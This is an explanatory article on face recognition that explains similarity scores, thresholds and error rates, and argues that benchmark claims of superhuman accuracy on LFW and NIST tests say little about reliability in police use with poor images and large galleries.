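# Why superhuman face recognition scores do not predict reliable judgments about people in the field

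## How face recognition works and how its errors are counted

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and measures how alike they are. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies to check passports, and police to try to identify people recorded on camera. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) write in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that such programs have reached "super-human scale and accuracy". Yet Robert Dillon, a Florida man, says police arrested him on a false match, and the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit reports fifteen known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results.

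### From a photograph to a score

The program first looks for a face in the image. It sometimes fails to find one, and how a tester handles these failures affects the result. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, ran a commercial forensic system and seven open ones on computer-generated faces. At its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces in video and security camera stills. Reducing the minimum distance it required between the eyes cut the failures to 3.3%. A tester who leaves out undetected faces can lose most of the difficult images without noticing.

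The program next aligns the face by shifting, turning and scaling it to fit a standard frame, which is a square of 112 by 112 pixels in the open systems Geradts tested. A neural network then converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers called an embedding (many police and government documents call it a template). Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, give the size of one of their models for embeddings of 512 numbers. Developers train the network so that embeddings of the same person are closer together than embeddings of different people.

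To compare two faces, the program compares their embeddings. A common measure is cosine similarity. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two embeddings, each scaled to length 1, the similarity score is

$$s = z_1 \cdot z_2$$

that is, multiply the lists number by number and add up the products. With embeddings of only two numbers, faces at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while faces at (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) would score 0.6. Identical embeddings score 1.

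The last step is to compare the similarity score with a threshold, above which the software reports a match. The system's owner chooses the threshold, since nothing in the two photographs determines what it should be. The same pair may therefore count as a match under one owner's setting but not under another's.

### One face against one, or one against many

At a passport gate, the software compares a new photograph of the traveller with the one in the passport. This is verification, or one-to-one (1:1) comparison. In identification (1:N), the software searches a gallery of N known faces for a match to the probe, an image of an unknown person. Police who scan passers-by in real time call the gallery a watchlist.

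Most identification programs compare the searched face with each face in the database separately, then sort the scores, according to *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms. A significant minority work differently, so testers must run actual searches to measure their search error rates. Either way, each face added to the database creates another chance of a false match, and Edakoth and colleagues note that identification needs a higher threshold than verification for the same level of security.

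A search can return only the faces that score above a threshold, or it can give a human reviewer a list of candidates, and the difference matters a great deal for police work. Patrick Grother, who works on the NIST tests, illustrates this in his slides with a toy search that scores eight gallery faces from 3.142 down to 0.016 (Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*). With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the top face. He calls the fully automatic version "lights out" identification. In what he calls an "investigation", there is no threshold, and the reviewer gets all eight faces.

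If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, a search with a well-chosen threshold will usually return no faces. The investigative search still returns the eight most similar faces in the gallery, and all eight are wrong.

Who is affected by a false match also depends on how the system is used. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test that the British measurement institute ran for the Home Office, describes two police uses. If an officer photographs someone in the street, a false match affects the person photographed. If a detective searches the gallery with a stored image after a crime, the person affected is someone in the gallery, who may have been nowhere near the scene.

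### Four error rates

Testers sort comparisons and searches by whether a correct answer exists. A mated comparison sets two images of one person side by side, and a non-mated comparison uses images of two people. A mated search is one where the person in the probe is in the gallery, and in a non-mated search he or she is absent. For one-to-one comparison at a threshold $T$, the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are

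$$\text{FMR} = \frac{\text{non-mated comparisons scoring at or above } T}{\text{all non-mated comparisons}}$$

$$\text{FNMR} = \frac{\text{mated comparisons scoring below } T}{\text{all mated comparisons}}$$

For searches, the corresponding measures are the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the true positive identification rate (TPIR):

$$\text{FPIR} = \frac{\text{non-mated searches returning any candidate at or above } T}{\text{all non-mated searches}}$$

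$$\text{TPIR} = \frac{\text{mated searches returning the right person}}{\text{all mated searches}}$$

NIST reports the complement of TPIR, the false negative identification rate: FNIR = 1 − TPIR.

The formulas leave some choices to the tester. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) specifies that the two people in a non-mated comparison should be of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Pairing young women with old men, for example, would produce a much lower and much less useful FMR. TPIR depends on how long a candidate list the tester allows, since a correct match ranked 150th counts as a success on a list of 200 but a miss on a list of ten. When the software cannot extract a face, the National Physical Laboratory treats the search as having returned nobody. This counts as a miss in a mated search, which lowers TPIR, but as a correct result in a non-mated search.

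FPIR is also a share of searches, not of people, so a search that returns fifty false candidates adds as much to it as a search that returns one. The laboratory counts false candidates with a separate measure, selectivity, which is the average number of candidates above the threshold in a non-mated search.

### What moving the threshold does

An invented test has ten mated and ten non-mated searches. In the mated searches, the right person always comes first, with scores of 97, 95, 93, 91, 88, 84, 79, 74, 66 and 58. In the non-mated searches, the highest-scoring wrong person gets 81, 76, 71, 67, 63, 61, 55, 52, 48 and 41.

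| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 90% | 60% |
| 70 | 80% | 30% |
| 80 | 60% | 10% |
| 90 | 40% | 0% |

Every row describes the same software on the same photographs. Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in every mated search, so a salesman could truthfully call it 100% accurate. But it also named an innocent person in every non-mated search.

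The National Physical Laboratory searched images of 401 volunteers against a gallery of about 180,000, most of them police custody photographs. With the threshold at 1,000 on this developer's scale, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and false positive identification rate (FPIR) were both 100%. At 2,010, FPIR fell to 5% and TPIR stayed at 100%. Between 3,052 and 3,981, the software made no errors in 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches, so thresholds in this range required no trade-off on these images. At 8,640, it missed one mated search in ten. The result is impressive, but the laboratory identified the error-free range from the scores of the same test, and the faces were in focus with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that users may have to adjust the threshold.

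Where the two sets of scores overlap, somebody has to decide which error is worse. In NIST's account of its 2019 study of demographic effects, Grother said that a false negative may only mean that a phone's owner has to try again, whereas a false positive in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

### Why "99.9% accurate" means nothing by itself

In a test where one pair of images in a thousand shows the same person, a program that rejected every pair would be right 99.9% of the time but would never recognise anyone.

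ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* properly reported that the Japanese company NEC had a false negative identification rate (FNIR) of 0.15% at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.001, but then described the systems as having "correctly identified individuals 99.85 percent of the time". The 99.85% covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. The FPIR covers searches for everyone else, and one in a thousand of those returned at least one false candidate. Both figures apply only to the threshold, gallery and kind of photograph used in the test.

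Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that software from the company Iris ID had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.0108 at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.000001 in the border-border test category. At a threshold that accepted one in a million comparisons of different people, the software rejected about one in 93 pairs of images of the same person. A reader can interpret the result from these two rates, but for an identification search they would also need the gallery size.

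Grother answers the question "how accurate is face recognition?" with a list of conditions. He writes that a search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality problems are limited. He then adds caveats about twins, covered faces, attacks and demographics. A detective trying to identify an unknown suspect usually cannot know beforehand whether that person is in the database.

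### Why a 93% score is not a 93% chance

According to Dillon's complaint, a sheriff's sergeant told the investigating officer that the software had found "a 93% match on facial features". This does not mean that the software had a 93% chance of being right, though most people would read it that way. NIST says that similarity scores cannot be read as probabilities of a match. Developers choose their own scales, and NIST mentions scales from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000. A score of 93 looks like a percentage only when the scale happens to end at 100.

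Grother uses two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, to show that a score means little on its own. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 scores the pair at 6,803.72, and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 scores it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would score that high with either algorithm. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gives 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but fails to match the pair. A Cogent algorithm from 2014 gives 2,521, a score that 48% of comparisons of different people would reach.

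Even within one program, two pairs of faces can have the same score, measured as cosine similarity, but different probabilities of showing the same person, depending on where their embeddings lie. Brown and Russell attribute this to training, which pushes pictures of the same person closer together than pictures of different people but does not fix what any particular distance means.

It is possible to do better, by calibrating the scores against pairs whose identities are known. Forensic laboratories increasingly report the result as a likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 1,000, Geradts explains, should mean that the observed score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show different people. This still isn't the probability that they show the same person. To get there, one has to multiply by the odds that held before the comparison:

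$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid s)}{P(\text{different} \mid s)} = \text{LR} \times \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

Suppose the man in a video is equally likely to be any of 10,000 men in a town, and software compares his face with a photograph of one of them. Before the comparison, the odds that they are the same man are 1 to 9,999. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the odds to about 1 to 10, a probability of roughly 9%. If other evidence had already narrowed the candidates to two equally likely men, the same ratio would give a probability of 99.9%. The photographs and the score are identical in both cases, so a program can't calculate the probability from the photographs alone.

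### Match, identity and treatment

When people say that the software "got a match", they may mean that the images match, that this is the person, or that someone should treat this person in a certain way. The error rates defined above apply most directly to the first claim, which means that the images' score passed the threshold.

A high score is not enough to establish identity, because software that measures resemblance also gives high scores to different people who look alike. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The algorithm never misidentified one as the other, but comparisons between them scored in the range typical of a single person. The laboratory left those comparisons out of its non-mated analysis, so its FPIR of 0% does not cover them. In Geradts's tests on synthetic faces, between 7% and 9% of look-alike pairs received a likelihood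 ratio above 100 in favour of their being the same person. On paper, police rules account for this limitation. The Jacksonville Beach police policy, as quoted in the *First Amended Complaint*, calls search results "strictly investigative leads" and requires the agency to determine identity itself before it acts.

A correct identification does not determine how the person should be treated. Among the uses NIST describes, a casino looks for high-rollers to offer them free hospitality, and a sports arena looks for people it wants to evict. The software could return the same score in both places. The operator supplies the reason for the welcome or the eviction. The operator also sets the threshold, and so decides which errors to tolerate before the camera records anyone.

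## What the claims of superhuman accuracy were measured on

The claim that software recognises faces better than people began with *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW), a collection of news photographs that Huang, Ramesh and colleagues released in 2007. The pictures came from Yahoo news stories whose captions named the people in them, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation. LFW contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, mostly politicians, athletes, entertainers and others in the news.

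### Six thousand pairs of press photographs

The standard LFW test is one-to-one and uses 6,000 pairs of images, divided into ten sets of 600. Half the pairs show the same person and half show two different people. Testers choose a threshold using nine of the sets, apply it to the tenth, and repeat until they have tested every set this way. The score is the average share of pairs that the program classifies correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

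Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, supplied the human score. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had ten of them judge each pair, and averaged the ten answers. The "human" in the later comparisons is therefore a small crowd, which usually does better than one person. The workers got 99.20% of the pairs right when they saw the whole picture and 97.53% when they saw only a tight crop of the face. When the researchers hid the face and left everything around it, the workers still got 94.27% right. Hair, clothes and background gave away most of the answers. (Two photographs of the same tennis player may well both have a tennis court in them.)

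Software caught up in 2014, after developers began training large neural networks on millions of faces. Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DeepFace*, trained Facebook's system on 4.4 million photographs of about 4,000 people and put "Closing the Gap to Human-Level Performance" in their subtitle. Lu and Tang (2014), at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, put "Surpassing Human-Level" in the title of their paper on a program called GaussianFace. Sun, Wang and Tang, at the same university, produced DeepID and DeepID2 that year. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained Google's system on at least 100 million images.

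| Who or what judged the pairs | Year | Correct | Mistakes in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, face hidden | 2009 | 94.27% | 344 |
| DeepFace | 2014 | 97.35% | 159 |
| DeepID | 2014 | 97.45% | 153 |
| People, face only | 2009 | 97.53% | 148 |
| GaussianFace | 2014 | 98.52% | 89 |
| DeepID2 | 2014 | 99.15% | 51 |
| People, whole picture | 2009 | 99.20% | 48 |
| FaceNet | 2015 | 99.63% | 22 |

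The first claims that software had beaten people compared it with people's scores when they saw only the face. FaceNet also beat people's score on the whole picture, by 26 pairs. These were real advances on a hard problem, because the photographs vary much more in lighting, pose and expression than passport pictures do.

A police force can learn very little from these scores. The test's non-mated pairs combine two people at random, without matching them for age, sex and ethnicity as NIST does. The scoring also weights false matches and false non-matches equally. And 3,000 non-mated pairs are too few to measure the very low false match rates that a search needs. If half of FaceNet's 22 mistakes were false matches, its false match rate was 11 in 3,000, or about one in 270. At that rate, a search through 180,000 faces, roughly the size of the gallery in the National Physical Laboratory's test,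 would return about 660 wrong people.

LFW's maintainers later warned on its website that no LFW score shows that an algorithm is suitable for commercial use. They noted that the collection has very few children, no babies, few people over 80 and relatively few women.

### Experts, students and algorithms on twenty hard pairs

Phillips (NIST), Yates and colleagues ran a much more demanding comparison, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018 as *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. They chose twenty pairs of photographs that untrained people and earlier software had found very difficult. Twelve pairs showed the same person, and eight showed two different people.

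The 184 participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from −3 (sure that these are different people) to +3 (sure that this is one person). They included three groups of face specialists. Forensic facial examiners compare faces professionally and may testify about their findings. Reviewers make quicker comparisons, often to produce leads. Super-recognisers have an unusual natural ability to recognise faces, but little or no training. The other participants were fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but not in faces, and untrained students. The face specialists had three months and could use their own tools, whereas the students saw each pair for 30 seconds.

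Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). If one takes a mated pair and a non-mated pair at random, and calls their ratings $r_m$ and $r_n$, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(r_m > r_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_m = r_n)$$

A person who always rates mated pairs higher scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Group or algorithm | Participants | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm from 2017 (the better of two) | – | 0.96 |
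| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Algorithm from 2017 (the other) | – | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | – | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | – | 0.68 |

In two years, the algorithms went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. This supports the word "superhuman" better than any result from LFW, because the people were skilled, motivated and under no time pressure. But the lead over the examiners, 0.96 to 0.93, is small. Twelve mated and eight non-mated pairs allow 96 comparisons of a mated pair with a non-mated one, and the lead is about three of those 96. Individual scores also varied widely within every group, so many examiners did better than the algorithm.

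The team then converted the best algorithm's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged them with the ratings of one examiner at a time. The median AUC of these combinations was 1.0, which means a perfect ordering of the twenty pairs, and was higher than the median for two examiners together. Without the algorithm, four examiners were needed to reach the same median. Averaging helps when the raters make different mistakes, as the examiners and the algorithm evidently did.

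In this experiment the examiner rated each pair without knowing the program's score, and a formula combined the two. A detective reviewing a candidate list has a different and harder task, because the program has already picked those faces for their resemblance. The AUC also does not involve a threshold. It measures how well someone ranks pairs, so it would not change if every rating rose by one point, even if that moved several innocent people from "unsure" to "same".

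People score differently on other tests. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers averaged 97% on a difficult matching test, against 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. The gap between the two expert groups could be due to chance. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale and agreed with each other more, while super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers. A claim that software beats people therefore depends considerably on which people were tested and how they expressed their doubts.

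### Strangers, friends and context

In nearly all such tests, people compare the faces of strangers, which they do badly. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, asked British participants to sort 40 photographs into one pile for each person. The photographs showed only two people, both Dutch celebrities, but the typical participant made seven or eight piles. Dutch participants, who knew the faces, had almost no trouble.

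Knowing a person helps people recognise them even in bad pictures. Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999), in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, showed security camera footage of university lecturers to students who knew them, students who did not, and police officers. The students who knew the lecturers recognised them very well. The others did poorly, and the officers' experience gave them no clear advantage.

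So software that beats people at matching pairs of strangers has beaten them at a task they do badly. This is the right comparison for border control, since an officer doesn't know the travellers. It is much less informative about whether software would do better than a suspect's neighbour or sister. The LFW comparison is also harder to interpret, because some of the online workers must have recognised the politicians and film stars in the pictures.

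People outside a laboratory also have more information than two faces. They know where somebody lives, hear a voice, see how a person walks, and can ask where he or she was on the day. Workers scored 94.27% on LFW with the faces hidden, which gives some idea of how much the surroundings of a face can contribute. Test designers remove this information because they want to measure face matching alone, but an investigator has no reason to ignore it.

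### How NIST tests the software

Another weakness of LFW as a test is that anyone can download it and tune a program to it. NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), known until 2023 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test, avoids this by running developers' software on photographs the developers have never seen. The evaluation is ongoing, and each developer can submit a new entry as often as every four months. A developer must do well in the one-to-one test before entering the one-to-many test. Most entrants are companies, and NIST calls their entries prototypes on its leaderboard, so a police force that cites a ranking has to check that it uses the version NIST tested.

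The photographs mostly come from government work. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, used 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits, largely police mugshots, of 12.3 million people. They also used 3.2 million webcam images, 200,000 side views and 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs. NIST later added tests that search border-crossing photographs for a match to a visa photograph. An official takes the visa pictures with a dedicated camera, in good light, and the subject faces forward without glasses. In the border pictures, heads tilt, the exposure varies and the frame may cut off part of the face.

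The miss rates of all the algorithms fell after NIST (2021) removed unsuitable images from the mugshot set. These were mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject. Removing them was reasonable, because an algorithm should not be penalized for failing to match a man to the face on his T-shirt, but an uncleaned police archive will still contain such images.

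The one-to-many leaderboard has separate scores for investigations and for automated uses such as aircraft boarding. The investigation scores measure how often the right person ranks first. For automated uses, the right person must also score above a strict threshold.

In 2019, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of good portraits in a gallery of 12 million. But NIST (2019), which reported that figure, also warned that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. A human had to decide those cases, so 0.1% is not the error rate of a fully automatic system.

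### What the leading entries score

In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the company whose algorithm the National Physical Laboratory tested, announced that it ranked first in most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios. These included the searches of border photographs with visa photographs and all the mugshot searches, including the one with a gallery of 12 million people. The company also reported that its errors in the visa and border test had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether a 40% reduction means a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

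Earlier rounds of NIST's testing indicate the general level of accuracy. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in February 2023 that Idemia "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces" in the mugshot category. The 12 million is the number of people in the gallery, not the number of searches. About one in 830 searches for someone in the gallery failed.

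According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST compared algorithms in April 2023 by their false negative identification rates at a false positive identification rate of 0.003. NEC's 0.15% in 2024 came with a stricter limit of 0.001, so if Idemia's 0.12% was measured at 0.003, it does not show that Idemia beat NEC.

The kind of photograph affects accuracy at least as much as the company that made the algorithm. NIST reports separate results for mugshots searched with other mugshots, with webcam pictures and with profile views, for visa photographs searched against border and kiosk pictures, and for photographs taken more than ten years apart. No single algorithm was the most accurate in every category in the 2023 round. Idemia led the 12-million mugshot search, the Chinese company SenseTime led on webcam images, CloudWalk, also Chinese,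 led on profiles and on visa and border images, and NEC led on mugshots taken at least twelve years apart.

The one-to-one test has more than 350 entries. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that the Iris ID program ranked only 112th on border photographs, at an FMR of one in a million. The leading companies included QazSmartVision, Paravision and Innovatrics. Here too, NIST does not always use the same threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports miss rates from comparing airport entry photographs with good portraits at an FMR of one in 100,000, which is ten times as lenient.

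NIST (2019) ran the submitted algorithms on the twenty difficult pairs from Phillips and colleagues. Apart from that small exercise, FRTE compares programs with each other. No panel of people searches the same 12 million mugshots, so a high rank in FRTE does not by itself show how a program compares with people.

### The Oxford critique and NIST's reply

Benchmarks like these have persuaded governments to deploy facial recognition. In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute say they think the benchmarks should not have done so. They accept that NIST's tests are invaluable for tracking progress, but object to using reported accuracies as high as 99.95% to predict how the technology will perform on a rainy street or in a crowded stadium.

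Much of their case is that a benchmark of clear still photographs captures little of what happens in the street, where people wear sunglasses and masks, turn away from the camera, move, and walk through patchy light. They acknowledge that 14% of the NIST dataset now consists of service-desk webcam pictures, but say these are still much simpler than surveillance footage.

Patrick Grother of NIST answered the critics by name in slides updated in December 2025. He concedes that their point is "inevitably true", because NIST does not hold images with every possible defect. But the archive is more varied than the critics suggest. Besides the side views and news photographs, NIST's one-to-one test has included pictures from child exploitation investigations, which were not posed for an official camera.

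Grother also thinks the critics have misunderstood where errors come from. Poor photographs make the software miss people, but false matches occur even with excellent portraits. This is because the algorithm rates some different people's faces as similar, more so in some demographic groups than in others. Blur and bad light can make false matches more or less common, depending on the algorithm, and he says researchers do not yet fully understand this effect. Canmetin and colleagues are therefore right that the benchmark understates how often the software misses people. But better cameras will not eliminate false matches, which lead to wrongful stops.

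Canmetin and colleagues also consider the benchmarks too small. Some systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, far more than the 12 million in NIST's gallery. Clearview, which sells face searches to police, claims more than 70 billion images, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) makes a similar complaint about academic tests, which typically have thousands of identities, while India's Aadhaar identity system covers over 1.4 billion people. Applying the NIST figures to a search of the whole internet is an extrapolation, but the objection doesn't apply to a police watchlist of a few thousand names, which is far smaller than the NIST gallery.

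Their complaint about representativeness is strongest for children. The National Physical Laboratory test that London's Metropolitan Police rely on had too few volunteers aged 12 to 18 and none under 12, although live cameras also scan schoolchildren. NIST's tests do not fill the whole gap, because its one-to-many demographic test uses only images of adults. Canmetin and colleagues also argue that training data lacks diversity, a fault in the product that testing on a representative sample would reveal.

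Face recognition algorithms have still improved greatly in NIST's tests. The share of searches in which the best algorithm failed to find a person who was in the gallery fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, the year of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018). The Federation of American Scientists says that error rates in some evaluations have halved about every two years. Even *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), which studies the effects of degraded images, finds that the technology outperforms many traditional forensic methods on high-quality images. Failures of software from 2016 may therefore not show how current products perform.

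NIST, however, has never offered its scores as a certificate. Its 2018 report states that naming a product does not mean that NIST endorses it or considers it the best available for the purpose. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* says the aim is to give government and police agencies information that helps them decide where and how to use the technology. Vendors are less careful. In its announcement, Idemia cited a high ranking for fairness and then told customers they could be confident that they "comply with the most demanding AI regulations in the world", although no NIST test measures compliance with a law.

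Grother said that a NIST study of face recognition for air travellers left out the cameras, which he called "an influential variable". NIST (2021) outlined further tests for airlines and immigration authorities to run with their own equipment, in the places where they would use it.

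## How poor images and large databases change the errors

A police search can differ from a NIST test in both the quality of the probe and the size of the gallery. A poor probe lowers the right person's score, while a large gallery raises the top score among the wrong people.

### Fewer false matches on worse pictures

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Maria Cuellar, Hon Kiu To and Arush Mehrotra measured how poor probe images affect face recognition. They generated 50,000 synthetic faces, removed those of children, and drew small samples from the rest. Each sample had a gallery of 167 faces and 167 probes, of which 83 showed someone in the gallery and 84 showed someone who was not. They repeated the experiment 256 times.

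The study degraded the probe images in five ways, each applied separately and to varying degrees. It changed the contrast, brightness or head angle, added horizontal blur to simulate a moving subject, or cut the resolution to as little as 1% of the original. ArcFace, an open recognition model, then compared each probe with the gallery and returned every face that passed the threshold its developers recommend.

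Misses became more common as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. Brightness and contrast had less effect. False positives mostly peaked near the original quality and became rarer as the images got worse, although low contrast or too much brightness could still produce many of them. The peak false positive rate was only about a twentieth of the peak miss rate.

Blurred pictures produce fewer false matches, which is surprising because one would expect a blurred face to look like everybody. The likely explanation is that blur lowers all the scores while the threshold stays fixed. Two strangers reach the threshold only if the pictures contain details in which they resemble each other, and blur removes these details along with the ones that identify the right person. Cuellar and colleagues point out that false matches are therefore most likely when the picture looks good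 and an investigator has the least reason to doubt the result.

The shape of these curves is more informative than their height, because a gallery of 167 is tiny, the generator may produce a narrower range of faces than a real population has, and the experiment used only one model. The test was also made easier by using the undamaged version of the probe as the enrolled person's gallery picture, so nobody had aged, changed their hair or stood in front of a different camera. But the researchers made the test harder by having the program process pictures in which it had found no face.

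A larger experiment on real people had a similar result. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, used police mugshots of 2,123 Black men as probes and searched galleries of up to 12,926 men. They set a threshold using good pictures and then degraded the probes. In the worst case, only about five pixels separated the eyes. (A US forensic standards body, quoted by Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) in *Peepers & Pixels*, says that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128.) At about five pixels, applying the same threshold found fewer than 2% of the men who were in the gallery but still correctly rejected nearly all the searches for men who were not.

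A system that reports only matches above a strict threshold will therefore err on poor images mostly by failing to identify people. Grother's caution that blur can increase false matches with some algorithms still applies, because neither experiment tested a commercial product.

### When the search has to return somebody

An investigative search, which has no threshold, returns candidates however bad the probe is, and there blur makes false matches more common.

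Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, examined searches that always return the highest-scoring face. They used each person's newest mugshot as the probe and the older ones as the gallery, then blurred or shrank the probes. With all three open models they tested, the scores of the correct matches fell, while those of the best wrong matches hardly changed.

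Suppose a clear probe image scores 0.70 against the right man and 0.40 against the most similar stranger, and the threshold is 0.55. If blur lowers the right man's score to 0.35 and leaves the stranger's at 0.40, neither reaches the threshold, so the search returns nobody and misses the right man. A search with no threshold would rank the stranger first.

In the experiment, the software ranked a wrong person first in over 1% of searches for women when the images had the heaviest blur, and in over 10% when the researchers shrank the face to 28 by 28 pixels. Searches for women produced more errors than searches for men. Bhatta and colleagues call these errors false positive identifications, but everyone they searched for was in the gallery, so their rate is not the FPIR defined earlier, which counts only searches for absent people. They also located and aligned the faces before giving them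 to the software, which a real system would have to do itself.

Bhatta and colleagues' finding about strangers' scores does not quite fit Cuellar and colleagues' explanation, in which those scores also fall. The two may not conflict, because the experiments used different faces, galleries and kinds of image damage. Both imply more misses when there is a threshold, but only Bhatta and colleagues measured what happens without one.

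A useful safeguard would detect when the person is not in the gallery, since every candidate is then wrong. Pangelinan and colleagues ran ten versions of a recognition model and accepted a result only if all ten ranked the same person first. In a gallery of 12,500 men with two pictures each, using good probe images, this rule accepted all the searches for enrolled men and rejected 93.9% of the searches for absent men. With the worst probe images, it accepted only 33.2% of the searches for enrolled men and rejected 98.4% of the searches for absent men.

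So when the person in the picture was not in the database, all ten versions returned the same innocent man in about 6% of searches with a good picture, but in under 2% with the worst pictures. As in the experiment on artificial faces, a clear picture made it easier to find a convincing look-alike.

When the rule accepted a search for an enrolled man, the identification was correct at least 97% of the time, even with the worst probes. With the best possible threshold, the figure for those probes was 66% to 84%, and no police force could know that threshold in advance, because the researchers chose it using the correct answers. The rule is promising, but agreement among the ten versions is weaker confirmation than agreement among ten unrelated products would be, because the versions had the same design and training pictures and differed only in their random starting values.

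### Faces that were small to begin with

All these experiments start with a good picture and damage it. Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss institute, also tested their models on TinyFace, a collection of faces that were already small when the camera recorded them (Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*). In searches of a gallery of about 157,000 images, their best model ranked the right person first 71% of the time and in the top twenty 77% of the time. In the other 23% of searches, someone could check all twenty candidates without seeing the right person.

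These models were built for small devices, so commercial software may do better than 71%. The figure still gives an idea of how much harder real low-resolution pictures are to recognize than the mugshots in NIST's tests.

Enlarging and restoring the faces with a neural network before the search reduced the share of searches that ranked the right person first from 71% to 65%, even though the restored pictures looked plausible. Sharpening an image from a security camera may therefore make it easier to look at but reduce an investigator's chance of finding the person.

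Luevano and colleagues also found that performance on artificially degraded images poorly predicts performance on real ones. Of the training methods they compared, the one that did best on artificially shrunken faces did worst on the real low-resolution faces in TinyFace, where it fell below a model with no such training. The experiments with artificial blur can therefore show which way errors move and why, but not what error rate to expect from a particular shop's camera.

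Real footage also has problems that blurring and shrinking test images do not reproduce. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024), for instance, reports that searches are less accurate when the person in the probe image is wearing sunglasses.

### How false matches add up

A large gallery causes errors even when every photograph is excellent. Suppose someone is absent from a gallery of $N$ people, and the software compares the probe with each of them separately. Each comparison has a probability FMR of wrongly reaching the threshold, and a probability 1 − FMR of correctly falling short. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all $N$ fall short is $(1-\text{FMR})^N$. In every other case, the search returns at least one wrong person:

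$$P(\text{at least one false match}) = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

This is the model of FPIR in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. The expected number of false matches in one search is simpler:

$$E(\text{false matches}) = N \times \text{FMR}$$

When the expected number is far below 1, the two formulas give nearly the same figure. At a false match rate of one in a million, which is the level NIST uses to rank one-to-one algorithms on border photographs, they give:

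| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.0018 | 0.18% |
| 1.6 million | 1.6 | 80% |
| 49 million | 49 | almost 100% |

The software, threshold and picture quality are the same in every row. With the small gallery, about one in 550 searches for a person who is not in it returns a match. With the largest, such a search typically returns about fifty people, all of them false matches.

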